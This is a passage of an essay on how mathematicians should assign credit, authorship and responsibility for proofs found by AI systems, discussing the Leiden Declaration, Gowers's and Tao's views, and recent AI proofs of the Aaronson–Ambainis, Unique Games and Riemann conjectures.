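Some signatories want human authors mainly so that someone takes responsibility for the proof. Hans-Christoph Grunau, a professor in Magdeburg, wrote in a comment in the Leiden Declaration's list of signatories that authors should take full responsibility both for developing a proof and for checking it. His position is stricter than that of the Declaration, which makes authors responsible for a proof's correctness however they obtained it.

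Gowers imagines a future in which an AI system reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds and formalizes its solutions. There would then be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". He asks whether mathematicians should really declare such results undesirable.

The thought experiment reaches its conclusion about responsibility too quickly. A proof assistant can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, whether the theorem is new, or whether the paper cites its sources. Someone still has to answer for all of this, but that person need not have found the proof, just as an auditor can vouch for accounts that someone else prepared. Mathematicians rarely had to separate the two roles before, because the person who vouched for a proof had usually found it too. Now that a human can vouch for a proof that an AI found, the need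 for a responsible human is no reason to credit that human with the discovery.

### The labour behind an AI proof

In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about quantum computing. Its research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, and the proof passed Lean's checks. The run relied on a good deal of human work.

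The conjecture bears on whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. In 1998, Beals and four colleagues showed that if a quantum computer looks T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the string's bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that he and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial's value varies appreciably from string to string, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it.

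A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when you flip that bit, averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter, at which point it knows roughly how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. If an influential bit always exists, this takes few enough steps to rule out an exponential quantum advantage on most strings.

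PSI says the proof builds on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Aaronson and Ambainis posed the conjecture that the system set out to prove, and the work of Beals and his colleagues connects that conjecture to quantum computers. Other people built the model and the software around it. The Declaration is right that AI doesn't replace this labour.

But none of these people proved the conjecture. If a mathematician had proved it with Reimer's ideas, the paper would have cited Reimer without making him an author. Human labour behind a result is therefore a reason to cite people, and perhaps to fund them, but it doesn't make them authors. There may also be too many contributors for shared credit to be useful to a hiring committee. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number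 theory of the past 50 years.

Bachman starts from much the same premise as the Declaration, that the body of proven mathematics is a product of humanity, but reaches the opposite conclusion. On this view, AI systems that build on that work advance something that belongs to everyone, and individuals may have to accept losing credit in exchange for faster progress, which is easier for someone who already has a permanent job.

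### Does every theorem need a human discoverer?

The unit-distance result is Gowers's main example of a theorem without a human discoverer. He was one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper explaining the proof, so he could have claimed some of the credit. He calls his colleagues' explanation wonderful and acknowledges that the model used difficult mathematics developed by humans, but he thinks no human should get credit for the solution. He suggests that if theorems one day stop being associated with mathematicians, that may be no worse than stars not being named after astronomers.

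GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, in a single attempt, a problem that Gowers liked and had thought hard about with younger collaborators. He found the experience strange and "not particularly pleasant", though he was glad to have the answers. But he distrusts the argument that mathematicians should resist AI because solving problems is satisfying, since that would slow mathematics for the enjoyment of a tiny fraction of the world's population.

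A better objection is that credit helps committees decide whom to hire. If more and more theorems have no human discoverer, young mathematicians will have fewer ways to show what they can do. Putting a human name on each AI theorem wouldn't solve this, because a committee would mostly learn who had access to a strong model and chose a good problem to give it.

How much credit a person deserves also varies. According to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's account, Levent Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge plainly deserves part of the credit, and much more than someone who typed one prompt, but a rule that credit belongs to humans doesn't distinguish between them.

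"Credit" can mean either a reward, such as a prize or a place on the author list, or an accurate report of who did what. Aaronson congratulated the two leaders of the PSI effort, David Turturean and Jim Halverson, and then "of course" Claude. Denying a model rewards is easy to defend, since it can't use a prize or a job, but failing to report that a model found the proof would mislead readers and conflict with the Leiden Declaration's own recommendation on disclosure. The declaration's recommendation on authorship makes most sense as a rule about rewards. Read that way, it allows a theorem to have no human discoverer, which is Gowers's view of the unit-distance result.

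### Credit for explaining a proof

Gowers would give most of the credit to whoever makes a proof understandable. He imagines that Person A gets a model to solve an important open problem in one attempt, with a formal proof that leaves no doubt about its correctness. Person B then works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. The credit Person B received would be less like admiration for talent or speed and more like the gratitude people feel towards someone who has written a beautiful textbook.

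The example is convincing partly because Person A did so little. Alpöge's months of work on the Riemann proof are harder to dismiss, even if someone else eventually explains the proof better.

Tao reaches a similar conclusion by asking what mathematicians want when they solve problems. Aiming only to solve as many as possible would reward wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify the proofs. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so it also needs a clear exposition. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to enter the settled theory of the field, with "its right proof rather than its first proof", in the form that textbooks pass on to students. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the most valuable and the slowest.

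AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones. Tao expects mathematics to move from proof scarcity to "proof abundance", in which proofs reach each stage faster than people can handle them. Explaining the 372 results in OpenAI's October release would take 124 person-years if each one took four specialists a month. Journals, prizes and hiring rules date from when finding the proof was usually the hard part. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to attach less prestige to being first and more to exposition, refereeing and canonicalization.

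In making this argument, Tao cites David Bessis's essay on the fall of the "theorem economy", a system that rewards mathematicians mainly for producing proofs. According to Boldt's summary, Bessis rejects the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that mathematics is a closed system with rules, like chess or Go. A chess move matters only for winning the game, but Bessis thinks a proof matters for the understanding it gives people.

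Boldt argues that anyone who publishes an AI-generated result should supply the prompts, a formal proof and a human-written explanation. In the explanation, they should correct the usual faults of AI writing by summarising long calculations, adding figures where they help, and describing why the result matters and where it might lead. Boldt wants the prompts because prompting could otherwise become a secret art, and compares this to sixteenth-century mathematicians hiding their solution of the cubic equation. Part of Boldt's case for human explanation is that experts have a better overview of their field than models do "at the current stage", so that part may not last.

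Gowers didn't sign the Declaration and Tao recommends it as a starting point, but they agree that explaining a proof deserves much more credit than it gets. Boldt and Bessis also put human understanding first, and the Declaration suggests possibly requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in AI results. The disagreement is over what to do with a correct proof that nobody has explained yet.

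### Testing Tao's talk rule

Tao argues that authors who can't give an expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He considers even a formally verified proof incomplete if no human can explain it.

Asking for a talk is useful even when the paper contains an explanation, because a talk tests whether the author understands the work. Hadari and Koberda point out that two identical papers, one by a human and one by an AI system, contain the same mathematics. Readers can no longer take a well-written paper as evidence that its author understood the subject, as they once did. A speaker could rehearse a script that a model wrote, but would have trouble with questions from specialists.

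The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem comes close to what Tao wants. In August, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved a special case of the conjecture. It covers quantum algorithms that read the input in batches, where the number of batches stays the same however long the input is. The four then studied the AI proof of the full conjecture and sent PSI comments. Aaronson linked to their exposition two days after the announcement. He hadn't yet understood the proof, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. But he trusted the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because these experts had understood it.

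Blanc and his colleagues could presumably give the talk, but Tao's rule applies to authors, and the four didn't produce the proof. If nobody at PSI could explain the proof, the rule would stop the company from publishing a theorem that specialists understand. The rule would work better if it required authors to name someone who can give the talk, whether or not that person helped find the proof. That would also give the explainers some of the recognition Gowers wants for them.

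Waiting for an explanation can also waste other researchers' time. Aaronson knew about the proof for several weeks but had to keep it secret until the announcement. He writes that some graduate students had organised their whole research around proving the conjecture. Any who were still working on it during those weeks were trying to prove something that had already been proved, and an early preprint would have spared them.

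The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published only a four-page note with the Lean code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages a joke, and that the real length is 60,000. Reading that at 40 pages a day would take more than four years. Alpöge also said he couldn't produce anything readable and suspected that most of the proof was unnecessary. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

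OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture lies between these cases. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate and a written paper, but Aaronson reported the day after its release that apparently no human had understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof was for, it combined claims from all over the paper into a reasonable answer. This gives some support to Gowers's expectation that models will become good at explaining proofs, although an OpenAI model had also produced the paper that she could not read unaided.

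| Tao's stage | Aaronson–Ambainis, 8 November | Unique Games, 7 October | Riemann hypothesis, late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Done | Done | Done |
| Verification | Lean certificate | Lean certificate | Lean certificate |
| Exposition | Written by four specialists | A paper that a specialist couldn't read without AI | Four-page note, no paper |
| Digestion and acceptance | A few experts understand it | Just starting | Nobody can say why it is true |
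| Settled theory | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

Under Tao's rule, neither the Riemann proof nor the Unique Games proof was ready to publish. That seems right for journal publication, because a journal paper should teach its readers something, but the rule is too strict if it also covers releasing the proof. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use those that need only the original version without worrying that the assumption is false, even if they don't understand the proof.

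Some mathematicians care most about the reliability of mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilization. By that standard, a certified proof has most of its value before anyone explains it.

Releasing the proof also lets people other than its author try to explain it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that a talk by Thorne in Cambridge drew a crowd almost too large for the lecture theatre. If Alpöge had waited until he could give an expert-level talk himself, Thorne and everyone else would have had no proof to study.

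In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. They rightly note that mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes and rely on what the community already knows, so formal completeness has never been the usual standard. But if a proof exists only once people understand it, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture became proved while four people were reading an argument that didn't change. It is simpler to say that the proof already existed and they came to understand it. Tao makes the same complaint with the word "incomplete", without denying that the theorem is true.

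### Could mathematical culture die out?

Gowers worries more about whether anyone will still understand theorems than about who owns them. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, there might be a far larger literature and no community that understands it.

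This hasn't happened so far. Hadari and Koberda describe how mathematicians responded to OpenAI's October release by organising seminars, writing expositions and looking for generalisations. But these mathematicians became experts before AI could do their work. Gowers worries about students who haven't yet decided whether to start training, and it will take years to get evidence about them.

Rewarding explanation might give those students a reason to become experts, but Gowers sees a weakness in his own proposal. A future version of ChatGPT might write each reader an ideal textbook based on their tastes and background. People could still learn mathematics privately, but it would no longer be a collective endeavour.

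If AI becomes better than people at explaining mathematics, rewarding good expositions would favour people who are good at generating them, which is already the problem with rewarding theorems. To preserve expertise, mathematicians would have to reward a person's understanding instead of the text. Tao's talk test is better suited to this than to deciding which proofs to release, since a hiring committee could ask a candidate to explain a proof and answer questions about it. Tao also lists *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, among the new projects he considers useful. A talk published there could count towards a job as a paper does now. Tao would restrict students' use of AI quite tightly, because producing correct homework doesn't train a mathematician.
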